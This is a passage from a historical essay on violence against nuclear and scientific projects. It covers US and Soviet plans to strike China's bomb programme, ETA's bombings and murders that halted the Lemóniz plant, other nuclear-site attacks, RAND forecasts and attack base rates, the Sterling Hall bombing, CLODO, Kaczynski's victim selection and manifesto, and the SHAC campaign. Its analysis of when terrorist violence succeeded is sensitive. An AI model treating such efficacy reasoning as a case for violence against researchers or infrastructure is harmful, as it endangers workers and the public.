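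That July, Kennedy nevertheless instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. He told Harriman that a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained, since the countries that lacked them shouted loudest.

Kennedy then discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler. He asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. Two years earlier he had backed a disastrous landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and he wanted no more operations based on hope. The two governments still agreed to set up a group to study raids. In December, after Kennedy's assassination, the American military completed a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so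 many flights that its chiefs suggested looking at nuclear weapons instead.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished the first detailed study by a civilian official of whether an attack on China's nuclear facilities was worth making. He saw advantages in destroying them, chiefly that India and perhaps Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. But he thought an attack would delay China's programme by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States might also have failed to find all the important sites. In an earlier study, Johnson had concluded that a nuclear-armed China would remain cautious because American forces were so much stronger. If he was right, even a successful strike would remove only a modest danger.

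On 15 September 1964, with a Chinese test apparently near, President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers decided it would be better to let the test happen than to attack without provocation. The president agreed. They left open the possibility of acting with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons were of no importance to either superpower. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

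Burr and Richelson say that Dobrynin's answer effectively settled the argument, although the president had already ruled out an unprovoked American attack. By then he was running for re-election as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep the war in Vietnam from growing into a war with China. The Soviet refusal removed the last version of the plan that he might have accepted.

The Americans also misjudged the programme they had considered bombing. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and believed that Baotou contained a plutonium reactor. The Baotou plant actually made materials for nuclear fuel and for enriching uranium. The uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they thought was behind schedule, had produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium by January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou, the most important plant, intact.

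Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and they note that China did not turn on its neighbours once it had the bomb. They are probably right, since an attack would have risked war to gain a few years. But Robert Johnson's worry about India was well founded, because India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

### The Soviet threat of 1969

Five years later, in August 1969, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Chinese troops had ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, that March, and further fighting had followed. Burr (2001) published the American record of the conversation in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, but leaves open whether Davydov was trying to frighten China, testing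 reactions to a real plan, or both.

American officials disagreed too. The State Department treated the question as a curiosity and put the chance of a strike below 50 percent. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on a memo that the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly. The French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, thought the Soviets wanted to scare China into negotiating.

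If the Soviet threat was meant to bring China to negotiations, it worked. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, finds that China had dismissed Soviet nuclear threats in the spring but took them seriously after 27 August, when the director of the CIA told the press that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments. Within weeks China agreed to talks. Its leaders then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and they fled Beijing in mid-October. On 18 October China put its small nuclear force on full alert, which Gerson says is the only time it has done so. The threat had therefore also made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

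The Soviet Union's reasons for not striking are less certain than those of the United States, because the best evidence comes from American estimates rather than Soviet records. American specialists argued that bombing could not permanently remove the Chinese military threat and might start a full-scale war. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had told a Pakistani visitor that China would answer an attack with a war that knew no boundaries. Gerson argues that China's leaders had little confidence in their few nuclear weapons and relied mainly on their huge army and the prospect of a long ground war. China kept its nuclear programme, and its fear of a Soviet attack helped push it towards better relations with the United States.

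### Hidden from the public, visible to rivals

Secrecy hid these weapons projects from the public far better than from rival states. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Manhattan Project, most of them without knowing what it was for, and the American public learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, years after Soviet intelligence had. American physicists began to withhold papers on uranium fission in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that such papers had vanished from the journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must therefore be working on a bomb.

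China did not announce any of its nuclear plants and gave some of them uninformative names, such as Plant 404. But the United States had aerial photographs of Lanzhou by September 1959, and in September 1964 the State Department told reporters that a Chinese test might come soon, more than two weeks before the test took place. Secrecy was much more effective at hiding how far the work inside the plants had got, which photographs could not show. That uncertainty was one of Robert Johnson's reasons against attacking.

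The secrecy that protected the Manhattan Project also slowed it. Groves divided the project into compartments and allowed scientists only the information they needed for their own tasks. The prominent physicist Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful elsewhere, partly because he found the policy so depressing. Leo Szilard, another project physicist, told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier without these barriers. Szilard was a fierce critic, and his estimate may be much too high. But even a few weeks' delay would have set the project back more than any known act of sabotage did.

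## Violence against nuclear power plants, 1970–1990

Companies could not build nuclear power stations in secret, as the Americans had built Los Alamos, because the stations needed building permits, thousands of construction workers and power lines across open country. Between 1970 and 1990, hijackers, guerrillas, separatists and a future Green politician threatened or attacked nuclear sites, but most of them delayed their targets little. The main exception was Lemóniz, a power station in northern Spain that was almost finished when work stopped in 1981 and never produced any electricity.

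### A power station near Bilbao

Iberduero, an electricity company with mostly Basque owners, began building the Lemóniz nuclear plant in 1972 on a cove about ten miles from Bilbao. It was to have two 930-megawatt reactors. Spain was still a dictatorship under Francisco Franco, and its nuclear plans were huge for a developing economy. According to *¿España nuclearizada?*, by de la Torre and Rubio-Varas, government and industry aimed for about 22,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985, enough for roughly half of the country's electricity. Iberduero wanted three more nuclear stations in the Basque Country and neighbouring Navarre.

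Iberduero started work on the Lemoiz plant before its paperwork was complete. The provisional local licence depended on full building plans, a rezoning of the land and an evacuation plan. Iberduero submitted its building plans only in 1976, and they were an incomplete copy of those for an American power station (Serra Riera 2026, *La central nuclear de Lemoiz y la formación del ecologismo vasco (1972-1987)*). There was no evacuation plan until 1981.

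Opposition became public after Franco died in November 1975. The following May, residents' and parents' associations formed the Commission for the Defence of a Non-Nuclear Basque Coast. José Allende, an economist and its best-known member, objected to putting reactors in such a small and crowded territory, but the Commission did not reject nuclear power as such. Between 30,000 and 60,000 people marched near the site that August, and between 150,000 and 200,000 marched in Bilbao in July 1977. By March 1978, both sides were using crowd estimates for political ends. The provincial government put one march that month at 6,000 people, and the Commission put it at 250,000.

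Another Iberduero project, at Deba, further along the coast, had already failed without violence. A local commission collected signatures and gave talks, the town council published a critical report, and the provincial government opposed the station. Iberduero withdrew in 1976. But it had not started building at Deba, whereas it had been spending money at Lemóniz for four years.

### ETA's bombs

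ETA ("Basque Homeland and Freedom") was an armed separatist group that had been killing people since 1968. An ETA document of 1960 suggested that atomic energy could guarantee the Basques' energy independence (López Romo, 2025, *El abrazo del oso*), but by 1977 the group's military wing had decided that the fight against Lemóniz was strategic.

ETA's first bomb, in June 1977, did minor damage to the builders' canteen. In December, ETA members attacked the police post guarding the site, and one of the attackers, David Álvarez, died of his wounds the next month. On 17 March 1978, a bomb in one of the reactors killed two workers, Alberto Negro and Andrés Guerra. On 13 June 1979, another bomb, placed among the turbines, killed a third worker, Ángel Baños.

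ETA described these deaths as unintended. It had warned Iberduero about the 1979 bomb and the company had told its staff, but Serra Riera thinks Baños probably missed the warning in the noise of the works. After the 1978 bomb, the anti-nuclear information service WISE blamed the authorities for ignoring precise warnings, according to its retrospective *25 Years ago*. Some protesters believed that Iberduero had left its workers inside on purpose.

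Ten days before Baños died, a Civil Guard police officer shot and killed Gladys del Estal, a 23-year-old environmentalist, at a peaceful sit-in in Navarre. A court later sentenced the officer to eighteen months for recklessness. López Romo argues that such deaths helped extremists make their case, though calls for ETA to bomb the station had been common at marches since the year before.

ETA made most of its attacks away from the site. López Romo counts 246 attacks in the campaign between 1977 and 1982, mostly on substations and pylons, with direct damage of 2,100 million pesetas. Other counts, some of which include street violence, reach about 300. Arozamena Ayala, in *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*, puts the investment in the project at 200,000 million pesetas. After several years of bombing, the direct damage amounted to about one per cent of that investment, and construction continued.

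### The murders of Ryan and Pascual

At the end of January 1981, ETA kidnapped José María Ryan, chief engineer of the Lemóniz nuclear power station, and demanded that its owner, Iberduero, demolish it within a week, which was impossible. About 10,000 people marched in Bilbao to demand Ryan's release, but ETA murdered him on 6 February.

Basques responded with a general strike, the first against ETA, according to the Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia, a Basque encyclopaedia. In Vitoria, 40,000 people demonstrated. Iberduero nevertheless suspended work on the station and said it would accept whatever the Basque parliament decided.

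It was unclear whether the Basque parliament had any right to decide the future of the Lemóniz nuclear station. Spain had given the Basque Country its own government only a year or so earlier, and the region's leaders proposed a referendum on the station. The Spanish government refused because energy policy was its responsibility. The Basque Nationalist Party, which ran the regional government, wanted the station to open, but with conditions that included an independent audit and an emergency plan. In March 1982, after five weeks of negotiation, the two governments and the utility Iberduero agreed that Iberduero would keep ownership of the station and a Basque public company would manage it.

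The new company was formally established on 5 May 1982. That day ETA shot dead Ángel Pascual, who had taken over Ryan's job. Pascual had received three letters telling him to resign. His son Iñigo tried to shield him, and a bullet hit the boy's hand.

Staff had already abandoned their jobs under threat after Ryan's murder, and stayed away until the week the Basque company was due to take over. After Pascual's murder, The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported the same month that staff had not yet decided whether to continue. Arozamena Ayala says the workforce then dispersed completely. ETA's threats were credible because it and other Basque armed groups killed 340 people between 1976 and 1982.

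The Christian Science Monitor reported that Iberduero had spent about $30 million repairing bombed installations. The company claimed to have lost far more, over $400 million in 1981 alone, from the halt in construction.

In September 1982 the central government took over the works by decree, intending to finish them. The Socialists won the general election the next month after promising a moratorium on new nuclear construction. In 1984 they stopped work on five reactors, including both at Lemóniz, and in 1994 Spain abandoned all five. Consumers repaid the investors through a surcharge on their electricity bills, which was expected to last until October 2015, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Spain's Nuclear History*.

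### Was it ETA that stopped Lemóniz?

Scholars disagree on how much ETA's violence mattered. Fernández, Cuevas and Vergara (2021), in *Controversia nuclear en España*, attribute the moratorium mainly to falling demand for electricity and the rising cost of borrowing. They treat ETA and the strength of local opposition as additional causes only at Lemóniz. Some of the writers they discuss think that ETA only delayed the station and that public rejection stopped it.

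Cost is a poor explanation for why Spain abandoned Lemóniz, although it is a strong one for the moratorium as a whole. Spain had plainly planned more stations than it needed, and the moratorium also stopped three reactors at Valdecaballeros and Trillo, which were far from the Basque Country and not part of ETA's campaign. But stopping a nearly finished station saves little, because most of the money has already been spent. The Christian Science Monitor described Lemóniz as practically finished when work stopped, yet Spain went on to complete Trillo I and Vandellós II, which were still under construction in 1984.

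Basques were divided over Lemóniz, although protesters described near-unanimous opposition. In a 1981 poll that López Romo cites, 37 per cent wanted to halt the plant permanently. Another 37 per cent would let it run, most of them on conditions such as Basque public control, and the rest had no opinion or would not give one. The March 1982 agreement met the condition of public control. Fear may have affected the answers, but it is hard to say in which direction, since people had reason to fear both ETA's threats and an accident.

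The dispute between the governments held the station up for a while after Ryan's murder, but they had settled it six weeks before Pascual's.

The timing is the best evidence that ETA's violence was decisive. In late 1980 the Spanish government authorised the storage of nuclear fuel at Lemóniz, and protesters thought the station was about to start up. Almaraz, another Spanish station, began operating in 1981. Without the kidnapping, the first reactor at Lemóniz would probably have been running by the end of 1982, when the Socialists took office, and their moratorium applied to reactors under construction, not to working ones. ETA delayed the station until a government willing to abandon it came to power. The violence was therefore probably necessary to stop Lemóniz, but it might have achieved only a delay if the Socialists had lost the election or Spain had needed the electricity. Even the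 Global Nonviolent Action Database, which catalogues peaceful campaigns, lists ETA's attacks among the reasons for the halt, along with public disapproval and declining support from the national government.

In one respect the murders made the station harder to close, because closing it now looked like surrender. José María Benegas, the leader of the Basque Socialists, had called for a halt in 1979. According to Fundación Disenso (2025), the think tank of the right-wing party Vox, he told the Basque parliament after the two murders that a halt would mean giving in to blackmail. Felipe González, the Socialists' national leader, agreed. Two years later González's government stopped the project anyway. González has since said he did so because of safety and radioactive waste, but as prime minister he would probably not have credited ETA even if its violence had influenced him.

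### What the violence did to the protesters

ETA's support harmed the anti-nuclear movement. The anti-nuclear activist Sabino Ormazabal recalled that the argument gradually changed from being for or against Lemóniz to being for or against ETA. José Ramón Recalde, a lawyer for the Commission, distanced himself from the movement after Ryan's murder and said that ETA polluted far more than nuclear power stations did. Other members were frightened. Koldo Unceta, of a Bilbao anti-nuclear committee, said they had been paralysed and had stayed silent.

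López Romo examined press reports of 84 anti-nuclear demonstrations between 1976 and 1982. Protesters chanted in praise of ETA at more than half of those reported in enough detail to tell. Police broke up 16 of the 43 demonstrations with such chants but only 3 of the 29 without them. The largest marches had all taken place by 1979, and López Romo thinks the murders of the engineers contributed to the later fall in attendance. None of the movement's main organisations publicly criticised ETA, and the anti-nuclear committees published death notices honouring ETA members who had blown themselves up while attacking Iberduero's installations.

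The radical flank effect was mixed. ETA drove away moderates and damaged the movement, but the movement achieved its goal of stopping Lemóniz. Recalde believed that ETA had closed the plant, though he did not accept that this justified the killing. Iñaki Gil de San Vicente, an activist on ETA's side of the movement, called the closure a strategic victory.

That belief, correct or not, led to further attacks. ETA attacked a motorway project at Leizarán around 1990, and the authorities changed the route. It then targeted the Basque high-speed railway and in 2008 murdered Inaxio Uria, the owner of a company working on it.

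### Oak Ridge, Atucha, Superphénix, Koeberg and Bataan

Attackers elsewhere did much less to stop nuclear projects. In November 1972 three men hijacked an American airliner, demanded $10 million and threatened to crash it into a research reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The laboratory shut the reactor down as a precaution. The airline paid part of the ransom and the hijackers flew on to Cuba, so Oak Ridge lost only a short period of operation. Two of the men had a grievance against the city of Detroit. They apparently chose the reactor to frighten the authorities into paying, not because they opposed nuclear research.

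In March 1973, Marxist guerrillas from the People's Revolutionary Army briefly seized the nearly completed Atucha plant, Argentina's first nuclear power station. They overpowered the guards, painted slogans and left. The reactor started up the following January, and there is no sign that the raid delayed it.

Superphénix, a French reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed, was also unfinished when somebody fired five rockets at it in January 1982. The rockets did little damage. In 2003, Chaïm Nissim, who had since served as a Green member of Geneva's cantonal parliament, admitted responsibility. Superphénix started up in 1985, and the French government closed it in the late 1990s because of its cost and poor performance, not because of the attack.

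The bombs at Koeberg, near Cape Town, caused the longest delay of these five cases. Rodney Wilkinson, who worked at the site, planted them in December 1982 for the armed wing of the African National Congress, which was fighting white minority rule. The reactors held no fuel and nobody died. The delay is usually estimated at about eighteen months, roughly as long as Lemóniz had stood idle when the Socialists won the Spanish election. But South Africa's government stayed in power and still wanted the plant, so it repaired the damage and opened Koeberg in 1984.

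Bataan, in the Philippines, resembles Lemóniz more closely, because it was complete by the mid-1980s and never opened. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, says in the guide to *The Nuclear Facilities Attack Database* that attacks contributed to its abandonment, but they can hardly have contributed much. In February 1986 a popular uprising removed President Ferdinand Marcos, whose associates were accused of taking bribes over the contract, and the Chernobyl disaster followed in April. The new government of Corazon Aquino then had strong reasons to leave the station switched off, particularly as critics had long warned about nearby volcanoes and earthquake faults. No one can say how many months of delay, if any, the attacks caused.

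### How RAND forecast the danger

In the 1970s American officials wanted to know who might attack nuclear sites, but they had very few attacks to learn from. RAND examined the question in a series of studies. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins (1977) wrote that some extremists and criminals had, or could get, the resources to sabotage a nuclear site, but that there was no evidence they had tried to acquire nuclear material. He rejected the idea that minor incidents must lead to major ones, and he thought it was impossible to say whether any existing group would carry out nuclear terrorism.

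Researchers next studied other crimes that resembled an attack on a nuclear site. In *Attributes of Potential Criminal Adversaries of U.S. Nuclear Programs*, DeLeon, Jenkins and colleagues (1978) looked for common features in the attackers' aims, planning and resources across five kinds of crime: major robberies by organised teams, terrorist assaults, military commando raids, industrial sabotage and symbolic bombings. Designers of security systems could use the findings to judge what a capable attacker might manage, but not to estimate how often attacks would occur, because a bank robber's skill does not show whether he would want to attack a reactor.

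Bass, Jenkins and colleagues (1980), in *Motivations and Possible Actions of Potential Criminal Adversaries of US Nuclear Programs*, used the same method to study motives. A nuclear site could attract political terrorists because sabotage might please people who already opposed nuclear power, and because a stolen weapon would give a group great leverage. They also listed anti-nuclear extremists, professional criminals, mentally ill people and resentful or disillusioned employees as potential adversaries, and advised the industry to prepare for a wide range of threats.

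That advice was sensible, but it is hard to call it a forecast because almost any attack would have fitted it. Hoffman (1986) made a testable claim in *Terrorism in the United States and the Potential Threat to Nuclear Facilities*. He reviewed the record of American ethnic separatists and émigrés, the radical left, and the racist and anti-government right, and concluded that these groups were unlikely to attack a defended site such as a nuclear weapons facility. He made an exception for a group acting for a foreign government, because it would have more resources and fewer political constraints.

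Hoffman's forecast has been fairly accurate for the United States. In May 1986 unknown saboteurs damaged power lines leading from the Palo Verde nuclear station in Arizona, well away from its guards. The forecast would have been wrong for Spain or Argentina, where ETA and the People's Revolutionary Army attacked guarded nuclear sites without fighting for any foreign government. Both groups were larger than the American ones and had more public support, and ETA's sympathisers lived all around Lemóniz. The RAND study of motives fits the attack at Koeberg better, since the attacker was an employee with political reasons. None of the four studies explicitly predicted the murder of engineers away from the site, which hurt Lemóniz most, although robbery and sabotage were among the crimes RAND studied and kidnapping was already a common terrorist tactic.

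It is impossible to know how much the guards contributed to the low number of attacks in the United States. They may have discouraged attackers, or American extremists may have had little interest in nuclear sites in the first place.

### Two databases

START's database lists 80 actual or seriously planned breaches of security at nuclear sites between 1961 and 2014. It includes thefts, sabotage by staff and break-ins by unarmed protesters, so many of the cases involved no violence. It leaves out sites that clearly held no nuclear material at the time.

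START made an exception for Lemóniz and Bataan, which had no fuel, because it judged that the attacks had helped to stop them from opening. This is a reasonable way to keep important cases, but it makes the database unsuitable for estimating how often attacks on construction sites succeed. An attack on a station without fuel is included if the station never opened, but normally left out if it opened on time. The estimated success rate would therefore be far too high, which is the problem Geddes described with choosing cases by their outcome.

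For *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* (2023), De Cauwer, Barten and colleagues searched the Global Terrorism Database, which START compiles from news reports, for words such as "nuclear" and "uranium". They kept 91 of more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2020. Their list covers the whole industry, including mines, transport companies and scientists. It excludes attacks by states, such as air raids on reactors, as well as threats and abandoned plots.

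The 91 incidents killed 19 people and injured 117. More than half the injuries came from a single violent protest in 2003 against a planned waste dump in South Korea. None of the attacks released radioactive material into the environment. Only 13 incidents struck nuclear power stations and 8 struck reactors under construction. The rest, more than three-quarters of the total, included sabotage of cables and pylons and attacks on suppliers (14 incidents) and on scientists or engineers (12).

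Anti-nuclear extremists carried out more attacks than any other type of group, but separatists and jihadists killed the most people. De Cauwer and colleagues find that the anti-nuclear attackers mostly targeted installations and building sites. Lemóniz fits this pattern, since the killers there were nationalists who had adopted the nuclear issue. The data include only 19 deaths, though, so one or two more bombings could have changed the pattern.

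### How often did attacks happen?

The 91 incidents occurred over 51 years, or about 1.8 a year worldwide. A base rate must also account for the number of targets. The world's power reactors ran for roughly 18,000 reactor-years between 1970 and 2020 (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), so there was about one incident for every 200 reactor-years. At that rate, a company that ran four reactors for fifty years could expect about one attack on some part of its business. If only the 13 attacks on power stations count, the rate falls to one in nearly 1,400 reactor-years.

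These figures could be wrong by a large factor. De Cauwer and colleagues record only 14 incidents in all of Spain over half a century, while López Romo reports 246 against Lemóniz and its owner in six years. A news report about a bombed pylon might not contain the word "nuclear", and the Global Terrorism Database probably omits many attacks from the 1970s and 1980s. Replacing the 14 Spanish incidents with the 246 would raise the world total to 323, or one for every 56 reactor-years. The counts for other countries may have similar omissions.

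Some of the 91 incidents perhaps should not be counted. Seven were committed by one man in Japan in 2015, who attacked a railway company because he thought it used too much electricity. Reactor-years are also a questionable denominator. Lemóniz never ran, so attacks on it were counted but it added no reactor-years, and targets such as a uranium mine or an engineer's car are not reactors.

Even a perfectly accurate average attack rate would have been little use to Ryan or Pascual. ETA attacked one project about 41 times a year, while most of the world's nuclear stations were probably never violently attacked in this period. A station director in 1977 could have judged the danger better by finding out whether an armed group was active nearby and had taken an interest in the station.

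## Bombs and intimidation against researchers, 1970–2009

Unlike the builders of Lemóniz, university researchers worked without guarded fences. In the late 1960s, American students began to seize and sometimes destroy computers on their own campuses (Larson 2023), and by 1969 the trade magazine *Business Automation* was warning that computers were no longer safe on campus. Over the next forty years, researchers also faced bombs and long campaigns of harassment that reached their families and their employers' banks.

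### The bombing of Sterling Hall

Early on 24 August 1970, a bomb in a stolen van exploded outside Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The bombers were trying to destroy the Army Mathematics Research Center, which occupied three floors of the building and did research for the US Army during the Vietnam War. They killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist who was working through the night in the basement, and injured four other people. Fassnacht's research had no connection with the centre, according to Erickson's *A somber remembrance marks the 50th anniversary of the Sterling Hall bombing*, and his father said that Fassnacht had also disliked the war.

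The physicists suffered most of the damage. A news item printed alongside Physics Today's *Kennedy urges greater Federal support for science* (1970) reported that Henry Barschall, whose nuclear physics project had 30 graduate students, did not know whether it would ever run again. Joseph Dillinger, who had supervised Fassnacht, had apparently lost all his best equipment. The item also described the mathematics offices as badly damaged, but the University of Wisconsin–Madison's history of the building, *Sterling Hall* (2017), states that the bomb did the centre little damage. The later account is probably more reliable, because the worst-hit areas were still too dangerous to enter at the end of August 1970. Even wrecked offices would not have stopped the centre for long, since its mathematicians worked mainly with paper and pencil.

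The centre moved into a new building in January 1971 (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2017). It also dropped "Army" from its name. The Army was still paying it $1.3 million a year in 1973, according to *Calculus for Conquest* (Science for the People, 1973), an article by scientists who opposed the centre. *An uneasy alliance* (Chandra and Robinson, 2005) dates the centre from 1956 to 1987, so the centre outlasted the bombing by about seventeen years.

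The bomb hurt the centre's opponents more than it hurt the centre. Science for the People wrote that large protests faded, action against the centre stopped, and the university blamed the whole antiwar movement for encouraging such acts. Fifty years later, On Wisconsin's *The Blast That Changed Everything* interviewed former students, many of whom thought the bombing had ruined the movement in Madison. Another former student, David Newman, disagreed, recalling that more people protested in 1972 than in the spring before the bomb. American troops were also coming home and the draft was winding down, which would have thinned the crowds anyway. Nationally, the movement still brought hundreds of thousands of people to Washington in April 1971. The bomb probably weakened protest in Madison for a year or two and had little effect elsewhere.

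In 1972 Science for the People tried persuasion, writing to the speakers at two of the centre's conferences and picketing outside. Norman Ryder, a prominent demographer, refused to attend because of what he knew about the centre, and Stuart Dreyfus of Berkeley said from the platform that he would decline such invitations in future. The two refusals did the Army little harm, but there is no sign that the bomb persuaded as many as two mathematicians to stop working for it.

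Three of the bombers, Karl and Dwight Armstrong and David Fine, eventually went to prison. The fourth suspect, Leo Burt, was still a fugitive in 2020.

### CLODO and the French computer firms

In April 1980 somebody wrecked computers at the Toulouse offices of Philips Data Systems, and two days later a bomb went off at the computer maker CII Honeywell Bull. The militant left-wing group Action Directe first claimed the attacks, as Computer Weekly's *AI interview* recounts, but a communiqué soon showed that a group called CLODO had carried them out. The name stood for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers and was also French slang for a tramp. CLODO claimed ten attacks by the end of 1983, two of which failed. The most destructive, in January 1983, hit the computer centre of the regional prefecture and reportedly caused 30 million francs of damage. Nobody was hurt in any of the attacks,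 and the police never caught the group.

CLODO's members said they worked with computers. They set out their reasons in a mock interview that they wrote and sent to a French magazine, translated as *The CLODO Speaks* (CLODO, 1983). They objected to computers because the army, the police and employers used them to keep files on people, watch them and get more profit out of them. They did not want to return to the past, and they thought computers could serve other ends. They blamed unemployment on a brutal society and did not consider it a reason to destroy microprocessors. Huck's *The French anarchists who took on sinister tech giants* rightly distinguishes them from people like Kaczynski, who wanted to abolish industrial technology.

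CLODO called its attacks mainly propaganda, but also claimed that the damage caused "substantial delays", without giving an example. The prefecture must have lost some working time, and perhaps some records, but the companies carried on, and by the end of the decade millions of French homes had a Minitel, a terminal connected to a national computer network. The group seems to have known how little it could do, because it called its own achievements pinpricks in the same interview. It also claimed, though nobody has been able to check, that its members secretly planted errors in their employers' software and that these cost more than the fires.

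### How Kaczynski chose his victims

Theodore Kaczynski was a mathematics professor at Berkeley before he moved to a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he posted or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. The FBI (2008) counts 24 injured. The press called him the Unabomber, after the FBI's code name for the case, whose first targets were universities and airlines.

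Kaczynski mostly picked people for the kind of work they did. His targets included computer scientists at Vanderbilt and Yale, electrical engineers at Berkeley, a geneticist in California, the president of an airline, and two computer shops. In a 1995 letter to the *New York Times*, he wrote that he was after scientists and engineers, especially in computing and genetics, and had nothing against professors of history or literature. He killed Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, because he thought Mosser's company manipulated people's attitudes.

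Kaczynski's victims stood for a system, so their identities mattered little to him, and he often hit someone other than the person he had targeted. A secretary opened the parcel meant for the Vanderbilt computer scientist. Hugh Scrutton, the first man he killed, owned a computer shop and happened to pick up a device left outside it. Gilbert Murray, the last, was a timber lobbyist who opened a parcel addressed to his predecessor. Of the three men killed, only Mosser was named on the package. A researcher could therefore be in danger without being important. EBSCO describes the recipients as "specific but highly idiosyncratic", and no one could have compiled a useful list of likely victims in advance.

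His motives were less pure than his letters suggested. In a private journal from 1971, he wrote that he wanted to kill out of personal revenge and did not expect to accomplish anything by it. This makes it harder to believe that the political argument he published later led him to violence, though it does not refute the argument itself.

### The argument of the manifesto

Kaczynski's 35,000-word essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, starts from the premise that people have a psychological need for goals that take real effort and that they pursue with some independence. In his view, industrial society meets their physical needs in return for obedience, so they turn to what he called surrogate activities, such as sport, career ambition and most scientific research. He argued that these never satisfy people for long, which leaves them depressed, anxious or angry.

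The next step in Kaczynski's argument concerns freedom. A new technology usually begins as an optional convenience. The car at first let people go where they liked, but once enough people drove, towns spread out, and those who had been happy to walk needed a car to get to work. Each advance can look worthwhile on its own, but together they leave people with less control over their lives. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* summarises his view of technology as a self-perpetuating system that traps even those nominally in charge of it. He extended this argument to intelligent machines and predicted that people might hand over so many decisions to them that switching them off would amount to suicide.

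He concluded from this that reform was hopeless. Society could not keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, he argued, because modern medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, computing and a large economy. He called for a revolution to bring the whole system down soon, because he thought a bigger system would do more harm when it fell. He admitted that a sudden breakdown would kill many people.

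The essay makes a good point about cars, which people who reject the rest of it have also made. A choice can disappear because of what everybody else chooses. But the claim that bad technologies cannot be separated from good ones is false as a general rule. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without giving up refrigeration, and many countries took lead out of petrol without giving up cars. A defender of Kaczynski could answer that the system gives up only what it doesn't need. That would make the theory very hard to test, since any successful reform would count as one the system had permitted.

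Kaczynski's psychological argument is weaker still. He had no good measurements of how satisfied people were before industry, and in most pre-industrial societies about half of all children died before they grew up. He later criticised other anarchists for romanticising primitive life, which makes his confidence that people were better off then even odder.

Kaczynski's argument gives no reason to send bombs to computer scientists, even if every step is accepted. If technology develops by its own logic and individuals cannot steer it, someone else will do the work of a scientist who is killed. Kaczynski partly saw this, and he meant the murders as publicity. He wrote in the essay that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression on the public. The murders did get him read, but they did not start a revolution.

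### Publication and arrest

In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed the essay. The editors of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had to weigh his threat against the chance that he might break his word and the danger of teaching other violent people that bombs could get them published. The Attorney General, Janet Reno, and the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, recommended publication, and investigators hoped that a reader would recognise the writing. The essay appeared that September in a *Post* supplement that both papers funded. ABA Journal's *April 3, 1996* describes publication as achieving his aim of promoting a worldwide revolution against industry.

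The essay also led to Kaczynski's capture. His brother David recognised ideas and phrases in it and contacted the FBI through a lawyer in January 1996, according to Time (2013). Agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on 3 April. He pleaded guilty in January 1998 and spent the rest of his life in prison.

No bomb arrived in the half year between the publication of Kaczynski's manifesto and his arrest, but he had once gone six years between attacks, so the pause is weak evidence that publication stopped him. Agents found a finished bomb in his cabin, which suggests that he had not given up. Publication was probably the right decision, because seventeen years of investigation had failed to find him. It was still risky, and it brought him readers, some of whom later became admirers.

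Kaczynski had little effect on research. In 1993 his bombs badly injured the geneticist Charles Epstein and, two days later, the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter, who lost part of his right hand and much of the sight in one eye. Epstein returned to work, and Gelernter went on teaching and writing about computers. In April 1995 Kaczynski sent letters warning two Nobel laureates, Richard Roberts and Phillip Sharp, to stop their genetic research, and both continued. Many universities became wary of unexpected parcels. But his 16 bombs were spread over 17 years and several professions, so any given scientist was very unlikely to receive one, and a frightened scientist could have satisfied him only by leaving technical work altogether.

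### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Animal-rights activists made narrower demands, and some kept up the pressure on the same people for years. The best-known militant group, the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), freed animals, broke equipment and burned buildings. Members of the Earth Liberation Front also carried out arson attacks on genetic-engineering research. According to HSToday, neither the ALF nor the Earth Liberation Front has caused a death. Smaller groups openly endorsed violence against individuals, though HSToday has found no deaths connected to them either. US federal officials counted 313 incidents against laboratories, fur farms and other animal enterprises between 1977 and mid-1993, most of them fairly minor.

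Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies at sites in England and New Jersey. In 1997 British television showed secretly filmed footage of the company's staff hitting beagles. Customers left, and two employees were convicted of cruelty. In 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to shut the company down.

SHAC's supporters targeted the firms that Huntingdon depended on. They demonstrated outside offices and homes, made threatening phone calls and damaged property. Some sent hoax bombs or falsely told neighbours that a manager was a paedophile. In February 2001 masked men beat Brian Cass, Huntingdon's managing director, outside his house. One of the attackers, David Blenkinsop, went to prison for three years.

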